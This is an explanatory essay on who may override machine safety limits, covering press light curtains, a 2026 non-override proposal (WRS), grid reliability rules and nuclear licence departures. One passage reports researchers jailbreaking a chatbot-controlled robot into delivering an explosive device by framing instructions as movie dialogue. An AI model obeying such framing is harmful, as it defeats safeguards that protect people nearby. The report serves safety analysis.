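# Should Orders and Laws Be Able to Override Safety Limits Built into Machines?

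## What does it mean to override a safety limit on a machine?

Many machines contain parts that exist only to stop them. A boiler's burner cuts out when the steam pressure gets too high, a lift stays still while its doors are open, and a factory press halts when a hand comes near the tool. Each of these machines has a safety limit, a condition enforced by hardware or software under which the machine must stop or may not act. A trip is the moment the limit takes effect. An interlock is a device, such as the lift's door contact, that prevents an action until a stated condition holds.

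To override a safety limit is to make the machine proceed even though the limit has tripped. People may want to do this for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty sensor or a belief that stopping is more dangerous than carrying on. People who work in industrial safety have long had to decide who, if anyone, may override a limit. The same question now arises for robots and weapons that run on AI software, and whether a plant manager, a military commander or a court could order one to carry on. A 2026 proposal would deny administrators that power. The general form of such a rule is a non-override clause, under which no approval, command or legal order can lift a safety limit once it has tripped. Much of the disagreement about it depends on what people mean by "override", which is easiest to see on a simple machine.

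### One trip, from the sensor to the reset

In a mechanical power press, a motor spins a flywheel, and a clutch connects the flywheel to a heavy slide, which comes down and stamps a sheet of metal between two dies. A brake stops the slide. An operator who feeds the sheets by hand is in danger while the slide is descending, and one common safeguard is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, a US workplace rule, sets requirements for nearly every part of the system that connects those beams to the brake.

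The sensor reading is the interruption of the light curtain's beams when a hand enters the field. The threshold is the size of the smallest object the curtain responds to; on a boiler it would be a pressure. The decision logic on a press checks whether something is in the field and whether the slide is moving down. If both are true, the control circuit must stop the slide. When the slide is moving up, the rule lets the employer mute the curtain, since the dies are opening and the operator may need to take out the finished part.

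The actuators that stop the press are the clutch, which releases, and the brake, which grips. The rule requires a friction brake that engages by itself unless outside power or force holds it off, so the press stops if the power fails. A press with a full-revolution clutch cannot stop mid-stroke once the clutch has engaged. The rule forbids light curtains on these presses, where nothing could act on the sensor's signal in time.

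Time is the crux of the design, because the slide keeps moving for a moment after the beams break. The rule therefore sets a minimum distance between the curtain and the dies:

Ds = 63 inches per second × Ts

Here Ds is the distance in inches, Ts is the press's stopping time in seconds, and 63 inches per second (about 1.6 metres per second) is the assumed speed of a hand. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs its curtain more than 12.6 inches from the dies. The workplace-safety agency's own guide, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, warns that this simple formula leaves things out, and gives a fuller one from an industry standard:

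Ds = 63 × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

The added terms are the response time of the control system (Tc), the response time of the curtain and its interface (Tr), an allowance for variation in the brake's performance (Tbm), and the extra depth a hand can reach before the curtain detects it (Dpf). If the first three add up to 0.08 seconds, the same press needs 17.6 inches plus Dpf.

Brakes also wear. If the stopping time rises from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, even the simple formula gives a minimum distance of 18.9 inches, so a curtain at 13 inches is too close to protect the operator. For presses where operators put their hands between the dies and rely on a curtain, the rule therefore requires a second safety limit, a brake monitor, which checks every stroke and blocks the next one if the stopping time has grown too long for the curtain's distance.

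The slide is now at rest, with the brake holding it where it stopped. This is the safe state, in which the machine cannot do the kind of harm the limit guards against. Leaving it takes a reset, which returns the machine to service after the cause of the trip has gone. Regulators try to ensure that a reset is deliberate. After someone uses the press's stop control, the clutch engages again only when the operator uses the normal starting controls. A neighbouring rule for rubber mills, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mechanical power presses* (2013), bans trip switches that reset themselves. The EU's Machinery Regulation, on EUR-Lex, similarly requires that releasing an emergency stop button permit a restart but not cause one.

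A safety system can trip when nobody is in danger, because components fail. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, sorts these failures by their effect. A "safe" failure may stop the plant unnecessarily, which engineers call a spurious or false trip. A "dangerous" failure may leave the system unable to act when it should, and if the diagnostics miss it, nobody knows until a test or an accident. The press rule favours safe failures by requiring that a fault in the light curtain leave the normal stop working and block the next stroke until someone has corrected the fault. The protection from such designs comes with false trips, which create much of the pressure to override safety limits.

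### Four acts that people call "override"

Suppose the curtain has just stopped the press and the operator has forty parts left to make. She can reset the press by taking her hand out, looking into the opening and starting again with the normal controls. A supervisor with a suitable switch could override the curtain by driving the slide down while the beams are still broken. A bypass disables a safety limit in advance. For example, a technician might have wired around the curtain before the shift began so that it could not trip. The remaining possibility is to change the threshold, by moving the curtain closer to the dies or programming it to ignore a few of its beams. The limit still trips, but later or only for larger objects.

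The risks differ a good deal. A reset leaves the protection intact. An override defeats it once, while the sensor is reporting danger and everyone present knows it. A bypass or a changed threshold can last for months after people have forgotten it, and the machine gives no sign of trouble in the meantime because the trip would have been that sign.

Existing rules handle each act separately. On thresholds, the EU regulation makes the manufacturer set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment, and forbids later changes to the settings, whether by operators or by a machine that learns, where these could create a hazard. OSHA accepts that a user may switch off some of a curtain's channels but then requires a greater safety distance, so that one change pays for the other. Bypasses are lawful under conditions. Where a machine has to run with a protective device disabled,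 for maintenance say, EUR-Lex lists four that the mode selector must meet together:

- it shuts out every other operating mode;
- hazardous functions run only while the operator keeps acting on the control;
- they run only in reduced-risk conditions, with no hazard from linked sequences;
- nothing that happens at the machine's sensors can set them off.

If a design cannot satisfy all four, the selector must activate other measures that secure the area where people are working. The US provisions on light curtains allow muting on the upstroke but contain no comparable procedure for a true override, which would complete a downstroke while the beams are broken.

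Industry sources distinguish "override" from related terms much less neatly than this. Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which are separate sets of sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down. The glossary of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines "override", "bypass" and "inhibit" identically, as a facility to change or prevent such a system's normal operation. Processing Magazine's *GLOSSARY OF TERMS* defines a bypass as an action taken to "override, defeat, disable or inhibit" a safety function. The engineering site Instrumentation Tools draws a different distinction, in which inhibiting cuts the sensor's signal before it reaches the logic, while overriding also substitutes a fixed value. It classes both as bypasses if somebody does them before a trip.

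Legal texts use "override" and "trip" in other senses. The EU regulation uses "overridden" to describe releasing an emergency stop, which is a reset. Under the US press rule, the stop control "shall override any other control", so the override stops the machine. The same rule uses "trip" to mean starting the press rather than stopping it.

These differences affect what a ban would do. EEMUA's entry mentions overrides during start-up, when a plant passes through conditions that would otherwise shut it down, and the protection is restored afterwards by hand or automatically. A rule against all "overrides" in this broad sense would outlaw a routine step in running a plant. A rule against overrides only in the narrow sense, after a trip, would allow that step, but unless it also covered bypasses and changes to thresholds, it would not stop a technician from bypassing the protection with a length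 of wire.

### Permission and mechanism

People who might want a limit lifted draw on three kinds of authority. The first is administrative approval, a permit or sign-off that an organisation or regulator issues through a set procedure. A typical use is to approve a bypass in a process plant. Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, refers its customers to the section on bypasses in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in those plants, and urges caution because a bypass removes protection and so makes operation riskier while it lasts. The second is command, an order within a hierarchy, such as from a foreman to an operator or an officer to a soldier. It rests on the subordinate's duty to obey and doesn't require a prior assessment. The third is a legal order, which is a statute, a regulation or a court's order. It comes from outside the hierarchy, so it binds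 the foreman and the officer too.

All three act on people rather than directly on machines. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, makes this point by comparing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are built into the robot, with the Machinery Regulation, which addresses the humans who design and build it. A signature on a permit has no effect on the valve that feeds the clutch. An authority can override a limit only if someone has a way to control the machine, such as a key switch, a password or a remote command.

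Permission to override a limit is therefore separate from the ability to do it, and a person can have one without the other. An operator who tapes over a sensor can get past the limit without being authorised to. A director may hold a signed authorisation but find that the press has no override switch. She could still send for an electrician to lift the limit, though the delay may be part of the protection.

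Regulators restrict people's ability to override safety limits, as well as their permission to do so. Under the EU regulation, guards must not be easy to bypass, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines must collect evidence of any intervention in their software, "legitimate or illegitimate". Sometimes the hardware also limits who can make a change. Two-hand controls on a press keep both of the operator's hands on buttons at a safe distance, and the US press rule requires employers to fix these controls in place so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can relocate them.

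### Stopping a machine and making it act

Most of the limits so far only stop something. The same light curtain can also start the press's stroke as soon as the operator's hands have left the field, with no button to push. Engineers call this presence-sensing device initiation, and US regulators treat it far more warily. In the guidance that J. J. Keller (2023) reprints, OSHA continues to prohibit it wherever current technology cannot do it safely, and approves it only for part-revolution presses whose shape prevents a person's body from entering the bed completely. Regulators are cautious because an operator can lose fingers if the curtain misses a hand and starts the press, while a false detection only wastes a stroke.

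Stopping a machine can be dangerous. A crane could drop its load when it stops lifting, and an aircraft cannot simply halt in flight. The EU regulation therefore requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and trigger protective movements where necessary. For autonomous mobile machines, Mahler describes a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe state, which may be in a different place.

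If a safety limit can only stop a machine, barring people from overriding it takes very little control away from them, because they can still stop the machine whenever they like. The EU safety rules on EUR-Lex already favor stopping, since they give stop controls priority over start controls and require the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Anyone at the press may stop it, so the dispute is about who may lift a stop. The worry that non-override clauses would leave people unable to restrain their machines therefore doesn't apply to the press.

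Some safety limits make a machine act. For example, a fire system may flood a room with gas when it detects smoke. A technician inside who tries to halt the discharge is, by definition, trying to override a safety limit, so a ban on overrides would prevent him from stopping the machine. Any argument for limits that no one can lift has to specify whether it concerns limits that make a machine act or limits that keep it from acting.

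### Safety limits and use restrictions

Suppliers of AI models also restrict how their systems are used. A supplier may forbid certain uses in its contract or train the model to decline certain requests. These use restrictions bar particular purposes, whereas a safety limit responds to a measured physical danger.

Use restrictions and physical safety limits fail in different ways. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports a case in which researchers got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails, by phrasing their instructions as movie dialogue. No wording will get a press past a working light curtain. If a supplier waives a clause in its contract, nothing physical changes, and whether the waiver was wise depends on one's view of the use. But if someone overrides the curtain, the press can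 close on a person's hand. The idea of a false trip also fits use restrictions badly, because an engineer can check whether the opening was empty but can't measure whether a supplier was right to rule out a purpose.

Debates about AI confuse safety limits with use restrictions because people call both "guardrails" and because, in both cases, the machine appears to disobey. When the Pentagon and an AI supplier disagreed over what the military could use the supplier's models for, they were arguing about use restrictions, though the dispute could be mistaken for one about safety limits. The reasons for preventing a foreman from disabling a light curtain do not show that a company should decide what a government does with software, and complaints about such a company are not arguments against the light curtain.

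Some cases are borderline. The EU regulation requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its "defined task and movement space". A sensor can check whether the machine stays within its movement space, but a task is closer to a purpose, and as Mahler points out, users often set a robot's tasks themselves and change them frequently.

AI-enabled robots make the line harder to draw, because the danger may depend on context that no single threshold captures. George Pappas, whose research Penn Engineering describes, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but harmful to pour onto a hand. His colleague Alexander Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for older robots, because designers could anticipate most of the risks. If a robot stops because a trained model detects a hand beneath the kettle, that stop is still a safety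 limit, since it guards against a physical danger. But it relies on the same kind of software as the guardrails that the movie dialogue defeated, and it is much harder to test than a row of light beams.

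## What does the proposed ban on overrides say, and how would it work?

In January 2026, Jing (Linda) Liu published a proposal to stop administrators from overriding safety limits that have tripped. She set out the rules in a technical specification, *The World Reliability Ruleset (WRS)* (2026), and argued for them in a companion paper, *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (2026). Her main concern is AI software that acts on the physical world, but the rules apply equally to older automation and to people who work through automated machines.

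WRS covers any action whose failure could cause irreversible physical harm, loss of life or life support, or the cascading collapse of a system such as a power grid. It also covers the deliberate use of force. Liu excludes anything a system does short of acting, such as reasoning, simulating and communicating. WRS therefore mostly concerns safety limits rather than use restrictions, although its rules on weapons come close to ruling out a purpose.

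### The wording of the clause

Section 2.7 of the specification is titled "Administrative Authorization Non-Override Clause", but it also covers commands and legal orders: "authorization status, command approval, or legal mandate does not alter execution eligibility". Liu uses "execution" to mean the point at which a decision becomes a physical act, such as a relay closing or a motor turning. She doesn't mention courts or statutes here, but "legal mandate" would ordinarily cover both. She ends the clause by saying that after a trip "no form of authorization constitutes execution legitimacy".

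Section 2.2 rules out the usual justifications for going ahead under such orders: urgency, the importance of the mission, the system's confidence, a commander's approval and the expected benefit. It ends by stating that "No exception mechanism exists within WRS."

Both provisions depend on the difference between permission and mechanism. Liu treats authorization as only permission to attempt an action, while the constraints determine whether the attempt has any physical effect. An order to restart a machine could still be lawful and bind the operator who receives it, but if the constraints blocked a restart, pressing the button would have no effect. Liu claims no regulatory authority for WRS and does not offer it as a replacement for legal judgment, so the clause would not release anyone from a duty to obey.

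The manufacturer would have to build the machine so that the button had no effect. Liu suggests hardware interlocks, firmware or control circuits that act before any movement starts, and leaves the choice to the builder. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a way to examine that choice in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*. They work for a security company, Havenlon, and published their method as a preprint without peer review. They ask which people or organisations, alone or together, can make an action happen, and they count the power to update, disable or route around a safeguard as well as the power to give commands. If an administrator can rewrite the rule inside a controller, the controller does not constrain that administrator. By this test, a maintenance engineer with the firmware password could have more power over a machine than a governor with a signed order, and section 2.7 alone would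 not change that.

### The emergency protocol

Section 2.8, immediately after the clause, gives people a way to make the machine proceed after all. Liu calls it the Emergency Override Protocol. It is for "rare, catastrophic conditions" in which a human authority decides that an irreversible action is necessary to prevent a larger, imminent harm. She attaches five requirements:

- an identified person must start the protocol, using authentication that he or she cannot later deny;
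- the machine must enter a clearly labelled state outside WRS, and responsibility passes to that person;
- the system must keep an unalterable record of the time, the person, the reason, the scope and the period of validity;
- the override may cover only stated actions and must expire, after which the machine returns to its blocked state;
- the records must show the action as "override-executed" and never as something WRS permitted.

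The protocol lets a person make the machine proceed despite a trip, so it is an override. Liu denies that it is an exception and describes it as a switch to a different mode of governance, in which a person has taken over from the automated rules. That distinction may matter for the records.

Much depends on details Liu leaves open. She doesn't specify who counts as a "human authority" or who issues the credentials. She mentions a two-person rule only as one possible way to build the confirmation step, so nobody else has to agree that there is an emergency. In Wu and colleagues' terms, one person with the right credential could bring about the action alone. The protocol also seems optional, since Liu writes that a system "MAY" switch modes. A manufacturer could presumably leave the feature out and still conform.

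Section 5.5 allows a less strict way out of WRS. If an action remains blocked and a human authority "insists on proceeding", the action goes ahead under the label "Non-WRS Execution State". Liu does not require a catastrophe for this, though she recommends recording a reason, a scope and a time limit. She introduces the label to analyse responsibility, not to legitimise unsafe actions. Even so, the section is hard to reconcile with section 2.8, which makes the emergency protocol the only way out of WRS.

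A Chinese specification, *WRS——世界可靠性规则集* (2026), is dated the same month and has the same version number, 1.0, but contains no emergency protocol. Its version of the clause is also blunter, allowing no authorization, command approval or legal authorization to override the constraints. It does keep the looser exit for people who insist. Liu presents each text as the canonical definition of WRS, and the Chinese one gives no day of publication, so it is unclear which is later.

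### Blocked unless every condition holds

Under WRS, an action stays blocked until the system has confirmed every constraint that applies to it. In the companion paper, Liu writes this as a Boolean formula, in which every term is either true or false. In slightly simpler notation:

Permitted ⟺ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Each c is a constraint, ∧ means "and", and ⟺ means "if and only if". One false term makes the whole expression false. Liu contrasts this with scoring systems, in which a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another. If such a system rated three factors out of 10 and required a total of 20, scores of 10, 9 and 2 would pass, even if the 2 was for an overheating battery cell. Under Liu's formula, the failed temperature check would block the action by itself.

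The non-override clause follows from the formula, which has no term for an order. Signing one changes none of the c's, so the result stays the same. There is no term for expected benefit either, which is why no benefit can compensate for a violation. The emergency protocol amounts to adding an alternative. Liu doesn't write it as a formula, but it would look like this:

Machine proceeds ⟺ (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) ∨ E

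Here ∨ means "or", and E is true while an authenticated person's emergency override is in force for that action. Liu can say that WRS has no exceptions because she counts only the bracketed part as WRS.

A constraint also counts as violated when the data are missing or ambiguous, so a failed thermometer blocks a battery just as a hot cell does. The press brake that grips when the power fails follows a similar principle, but Liu goes further by ruling out any appeal to probability. Even if the engineers are 99 per cent sure that only the thermometer is at fault, the battery stays off until somebody repairs the thermometer.

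Unlike the constraints on physical conditions, one constraint requires an identifiable person to accept responsibility for the action before it starts. If that person is offline, the machine waits. People can therefore stop the machine by withholding acceptance, but their acceptance isn't enough to start it.

Permission also lapses whenever the machine's state, mode or surroundings change. The system must then check the constraints again, and the action has to wait for the result. A battery's temperature is always drifting, so applying this rule literally would constantly interrupt the supply. A builder would have to decide which changes count.

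WRS has seven such core rules. Liu adds further sets for energy, motion, infrastructure, life support and force. Each added rule specifies an irreversible consequence to prevent, a threshold for blocking the action and the core rule behind it. The added rules can add vetoes but never remove them, and where several sets apply, a veto from any of them is enough to block the action.

Constraints of this kind are easier to check with a thermometer than with a trained model that looks for a hand under a kettle. Liu addresses this in a non-binding part of the specification, which describes the evidence people should have before trusting a system with irreversible actions. The system's physical outputs should stay within limits declared in advance, and outsiders should be able to verify its measurements without relying on its reports. A new sensor or an updated model may require a new assessment.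 Liu does not explain how anyone could meet these standards for a trained model.

### Where human judgment comes in

Liu assigns the question of whether an action is wise to LERA, the Linda Energy Reliability Architecture, rather than to WRS. She had described LERA earlier, in *LERA* (2026). Its judgment layer, LERA-J, uses algorithms, fixed rules and people to assess whether an action should happen. A gate, LERA-G, keeps the machine inert until it receives a valid signal from that layer. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which lets no current flow until it closes. WRS sits below the gate, as the last check before the machine moves.

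A governor's order belongs in LERA, the earlier stage, where it might persuade the people who contribute to the judgment. An action that passes LERA's gate still has to pass WRS. Winston Battery's *LERA Architecture*, a page on the company website that also hosts Liu's specifications, lists further components for controlling changes to the rules, physically enforcing blocks and reviewing incidents. The control on rule changes is meant to stop people from quietly loosening the limits over time, and a system would need something like it to deal with the engineer who has the firmware password.

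In the specification, Liu calls WRS "structurally dependent" on LERA but also "independently deployable" beneath any other system of judgment. A factory using WRS without LERA would have to supply its own system of judgment, because WRS can only veto. Adding LERA would not fully solve this, because the two systems can hold a machine back but cannot require it to continue when stopping is more dangerous.

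### A hot battery and a hospital

For example, a grid battery might supply a town and its hospital. Its designers limit each cell to 60 °C because an overheated cell can start a fire that spreads to its neighbours. The figure is invented, and Liu gives no temperatures. But in the companion paper she uses a similar limit, on temperature gradients within the battery, as an example of a veto that holds no matter how much energy people outside need.

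On a hot afternoon, one cell reaches 63 °C. This violates the temperature constraint, so the battery must stop discharging at once. The hospital's generator fails to start, and the intensive care unit has an hour of reserve power left.

The hospital asks the operator to reconnect the battery. Under section 2.2, neither the urgency nor the benefit to the patients justifies this. The operator can't raise the limit to 65 °C either, because Liu forbids people to justify an action by adjusting a threshold that the machine has already reached. He also can't justify reconnecting the battery by arguing that a fire is unlikely.

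Liu's rules don't resolve whether the battery should be disconnected when patients depend on it. Her life-support rules block actions that could cause irreversible harm to people who depend on a machine. If disconnecting the battery counts as an action, those rules forbid disconnecting it, and the energy rules forbid discharging it. Liu gives no set of rules priority over another, yet the battery has to be either connected or disconnected. She seems to assume that stopping is not an action. In one medical illustration, she keeps basic life support running when a patient's monitor gives unreliable readings, but the illustration isn't binding, and she doesn't extend it to the power supply behind the equipment.

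The governor now signs an order to restart the battery, which is the case section 2.7 addresses. The order may require the operator to try, but when he presses the start button, the battery stays disconnected because the temperature constraint is still not met. The same would happen under a court order.

Suppose a technician then finds that the sensor was faulty and no cell was ever above 40 °C. The trip was false, but the battery still has to stay off because the system has no reliable reading for that cell. Liu describes a similar case, in which a storage system must stop because its temperature monitors fail intermittently, even though it is operating within its rating and has been stable in the past. Once the technician fits a working sensor, the system can confirm the temperature and the operator can attempt a reset.

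The operator can also attempt a restart if the cells really were hot and have since cooled. In the English specification, Liu requires someone to clear the block formally after a sensor or data failure, but doesn't specify who. In the Chinese text, which is more explicit, Liu treats every restart as a new request and forbids the machine to resume merely because its readings have returned to normal. Every constraint must be met again, including the requirement that a person accept responsibility. At this stage the operator can finally obey the governor's order, and the battery will start.

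If the cells are still at 63 °C and the patients can't wait, the outcome depends on the emergency protocol. Under the English specification, the governor could log in, if she has the credential, state her reason and authorise the battery to supply the hospital for, say, two hours. The battery would run hot, with the fire risk that the limit was meant to prevent, and then block itself again. In Liu's view, responsibility for the result passes to the governor. The Chinese text has no such procedure and only acknowledges that a person who insists on going ahead is no longer acting under WRS. If the manufacturer has built no way to go ahead, the battery stays off.

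The governor therefore can't lift the limit by ordering someone else to restart the battery, but she may be able to lift it by her own authenticated act. This still restricts her, because her name, her reason and a time limit go on the record. But it is much weaker than a limit that no one can lift, and the Chinese text is a better starting point for anyone who wants one.

### Does the rule avoid trade-offs?

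Liu claims in the companion paper that WRS makes no trade-offs between safety and performance. Apart from the emergency protocol, this is true once a limit has tripped. But choosing the limit of 60 °C meant trading the risk of fire against the risk of losing power. The battery might trip on many summer afternoons if the limit were 45 °C, leaving the hospital without power more often, while a limit of 75 °C would seldom trip but would raise the risk of fire.

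The designers chose 60 °C over 40 °C because they thought a fire at 40 °C was very unlikely. Liu's principle that a low probability does not weaken a prohibition can apply only after someone has used probabilities to decide what to prohibit.

The specification partly hides this choice because its thresholds are in words, not numbers. Several contain a judgment about how much risk or delay is tolerable. For example, one infrastructure rule depends on whether a system can recover within an "acceptable time frame". Without such judgments, the rules would stop almost everything. Under one motion rule, a machine must not start moving if inertia could still cause harm after a stop command. A power press fails that test on every stroke because its slide takes a moment to stop. The safety distance in the US press rule allows for this delay only up to an assumed hand speed, so a faster hand could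 still get hurt. Factories can use presses because regulators accepted that risk.

Liu nearly concedes the point. She acknowledges that WRS does not guarantee that a system will be available, and describes a permanent block as a choice "prioritizing irreversibility avoidance over operational continuity". That description makes the trade-off sound better than it is, because the deaths of the hospital's patients would also be irreversible.

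WRS puts the trade-off at the design stage and forbids people to make it again during an emergency. There is a serious case for this. The designer has time and test data but knows nothing about the hospital. The governor does know about it, but has an hour to decide and perhaps no engineer to ask. The disagreement is about whose ignorance is more dangerous, and Liu's formula can't be used to settle that.

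### The proposal's standing

WRS has one author, Liu, who describes herself as an independent researcher. Her email address is at Winston Battery, whose website hosts both specifications and the companion paper, but those documents don't explain her connection with the company. The commercial link may matter, although a battery company would also bear some of the cost of a rule that keeps batteries switched off. Liu posted the LERA paper on arXiv, a preprint server that does not peer-review papers. WRS does not seem to have appeared there.

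As of October 2026, there was no public sign that either framework had passed peer review, been adopted by a manufacturer or regulator, or been tested on a machine. This is only weak evidence, since the documents were nine months old and a company might keep its trials private. Liu offers WRS as a baseline for testing and lists more robust implementations, emergency procedures and legal liability as future work.

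Her account of what is new in WRS deserves some scepticism. She compares it with AI governance frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and calls it a "missing primitive". The companion paper cites a book on safety engineering but no standard for industrial safety systems. Blocking by default is familiar in that field, where engineers have had to write detailed rules about who may override an automatic shutdown.

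## How do existing industries decide who may override a safety limit?

Power grids, nuclear plants, airliners and factories all have safety limits that someone in charge may want to lift. Their rules differ on who may override a limit, under what conditions and by what physical means, and on what record must be kept. Some of these rules govern what a person may do, while others govern how a manufacturer builds the machine.

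### Orders on the power grid

Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so some companies have the power to give orders to others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's standards for this hierarchy. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area. Below it, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines and balancing authorities match generation to demand. The companies that run power stations and local networks take instructions from all of them.

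NERC's *Transmission Operations* (standard TOP-001-6) requires a company to obey each instruction from its transmission operator or balancing authority unless the instruction "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) makes the same exceptions for instructions from the reliability coordinator, which is at the top of the hierarchy.

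Suppose a transmission operator orders the owner of the hot battery to reconnect it while a cell is still at 63 °C. Assuming the owner counts as a generator operator, it may refuse because reconnecting would violate the battery's temperature limit. It must tell the transmission operator that it can't comply and keep evidence. NERC expects a copy of the requirement that the instruction would have violated, so an engineer's opinion would not be enough. A company that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs its limits in writing, which also makes it harder to invent a limit as an excuse.

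The two exceptions separate what equipment can't do from what it isn't permitted to do. A generator that has tripped and can't restart falls under physical impossibility, while one that could run only by breaking a safety rule falls under the other exception. NERC's drafters added the wording on physical impossibility when they revised TOP-001, to match the standard for reliability coordinators, according to NERC (2015).

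This exception resembles a non-override clause but is weaker, because NERC protects a company that refuses an instruction but does not itself forbid the company to comply. If the battery's owner chose to risk reconnecting, TOP-001 would not forbid it, although the underlying safety requirement might. The exception also depends on rules made by others. If a government suspends one of those rules, as it may try to do with an emergency order to keep a power station running, the company can no longer use that rule as a reason to refuse.

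NERC lets a transmission operator exceed certain limits that protect the wider grid, but not continuously for longer than a time set for each limit. The operator must ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, and it must start a plan to correct any limit that the grid has exceeded. WRS, by contrast, allows no grace period for an action that violates a constraint.

### Shutting down and restarting a reactor

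US nuclear rules put two layers of protection around a reactor. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations, defines "safety limit" more narrowly than engineers do elsewhere, as a bound on an important variable, such as coolant pressure, that protects the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. The plant's owner must also choose settings for the automatic protection so that it corrects the problem before the variable reaches that bound.

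If the variable passes the bound anyway, the owner must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), review the cause and record the basis for its corrective action. The reactor must then stay off until the NRC authorises a restart, which nobody at the plant can do, however senior.

This rule is firm, but it gives administrators the power that Liu would deny them, because the Commission's approval ends the block on restarting. The review is meant to make the restart a reset and not an override, but section 50.36 lists no physical condition that must hold before the Commission may approve it. Section 50.54 in eCFR sets a more exact test for restarting after an earthquake shutdown. Owners of plants that use the NRC's newer earthquake criteria must demonstrate that the features needed for safe operation have suffered no functional damage.

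The equipment's design also limits what operators can override. NRC (1999) quotes IEEE 279, an engineering standard for reactor protection systems, which defines the protective function to include "the initiation and completion of the protective action". The standard also requires that an action, once begun, run to its end, and that an operator act deliberately to return to operation. An operator who changes their mind halfway through an automatic shutdown should therefore be unable to cancel it.

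One provision of section 50.36 addresses the problem that Liu leaves open, of what to do when stopping is more dangerous than continuing. When a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel exceeds a safety limit, its owner must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless doing so "would further reduce the margin of safety". The section makes no such exception for reactors, presumably because the regulators expected shutting down a reactor to be safer.

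### Departing from a nuclear licence

Until the early 1980s, US nuclear regulations did not allow plants to depart from their licences in any circumstances. NRC (1982) proposed to end that ban, partly because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor there had accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor when the reactor's pressure falls. To keep the nitrogen out of the core, operators had to isolate these tanks while the reactor system was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen this during licensing, and the technical specifications, the detailed operating rules in a plant's licence, prohibited it.

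The NRC gave other reasons too. Several failures at once could bring emergency procedures into conflict, and an accident could take a different course from the one the procedures were written for. A routine test might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew, or put equipment they needed out of use. Owners were reluctant to break the terms of their licences, the NRC wrote, so insisting on full compliance could get in the way of protecting the public.

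The rule that followed in 1983, section 50.54(x), lets an owner take "reasonable action" that departs from the licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" action within the licence that would protect the public adequately or equally well. Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator, who holds a more advanced qualification than an ordinary reactor operator, to approve the action beforehand. The notification rule in eCFR requires the owner to report the departure to the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

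After Three Mile Island, an NRC review group had recommended a stricter procedure, in which the most senior company and NRC staff available would both have to agree. The Commission rejected the requirement that its own staff agree. It reasoned that such approval would amount to changing the licence without the proper procedure, and that an emergency might leave no time for it. The requirement would also move responsibility for safety from the owner to the regulator, and the NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge the action. Liu worries about administrators who approve what they don't understand. The Commission had a similar worry about its own staff, but it let people at the plant decide instead of banning overrides.

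It later became less clear how much the people who approve a departure need to know. In 1982 Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, wanted a senior reactor operator to decide because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis for the technical specifications. A 2004 industry template for security plans went further and required even the official in charge of an emergency to get a licensed senior operator's approval. The NRC's draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), instead passes the decision to someone above the senior operator in the chain of command, if one is available. That person needs neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement, though companies may still require that agreement. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* dates the final guidance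 to October 2008.

On that reading, a manager can approve a departure by rank alone, which is close to what Liu wants to prevent. The manager would still have to satisfy the conditions in section 50.54(x), and the NRC could act afterwards if the departure was unreasonable.

Section 50.54(x) permits people to depart from the terms of a licence, but it does not provide a way to defeat the plant's automatic protection or require the designer to fit an override switch. The NRC's examples in 1982 all involved crews trying to bring an accident under control, rather than owners wanting to keep a reactor generating. The words "public health and safety" might cover a hospital about to lose its electricity, but that would be far from the cases the Commission had in mind.

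### Other ways around a nuclear licence, and one way to refuse

A separate provision, section 50.54(dd), lets an owner depart from its licence in a national security emergency established by Congress or the President. The departure must be immediately necessary for objectives set by the "national command authority" and passed on through the NRC, and there must be no obvious way to meet them within the licence. eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* repeats the provision for plants under Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors.

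This contradicts a non-override clause more plainly than the public-safety rule does, because the reason for departing from a licence condition need not concern safety at the plant. The requirement in section 50.54(y) for a senior operator's approval doesn't apply to it either. But the owner "may" depart from the condition, so the provision permits a departure but does not by itself compel one.

The NRC's staff can also choose not to enforce a licence condition for more ordinary reasons. In older guidance, the NRC allowed this when strict compliance would disturb the plant unnecessarily, require tests unsuited to its current state or delay its start-up, with no corresponding benefit to health and safety. This is the kind of administrative approval Liu has in mind, and it exists because detailed licences sometimes require things that serve no purpose. Like the emergency rules, it changes what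 the NRC will penalise without changing the equipment.

The provision in Part 53 closest to Liu's idea concerns load following, in which a power station adjusts its output as demand on the grid changes. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* permits this only if the plant can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment can't meet. The refusal can come from a qualified operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system that acts at more cautious settings than the reactor's ordinary protection.

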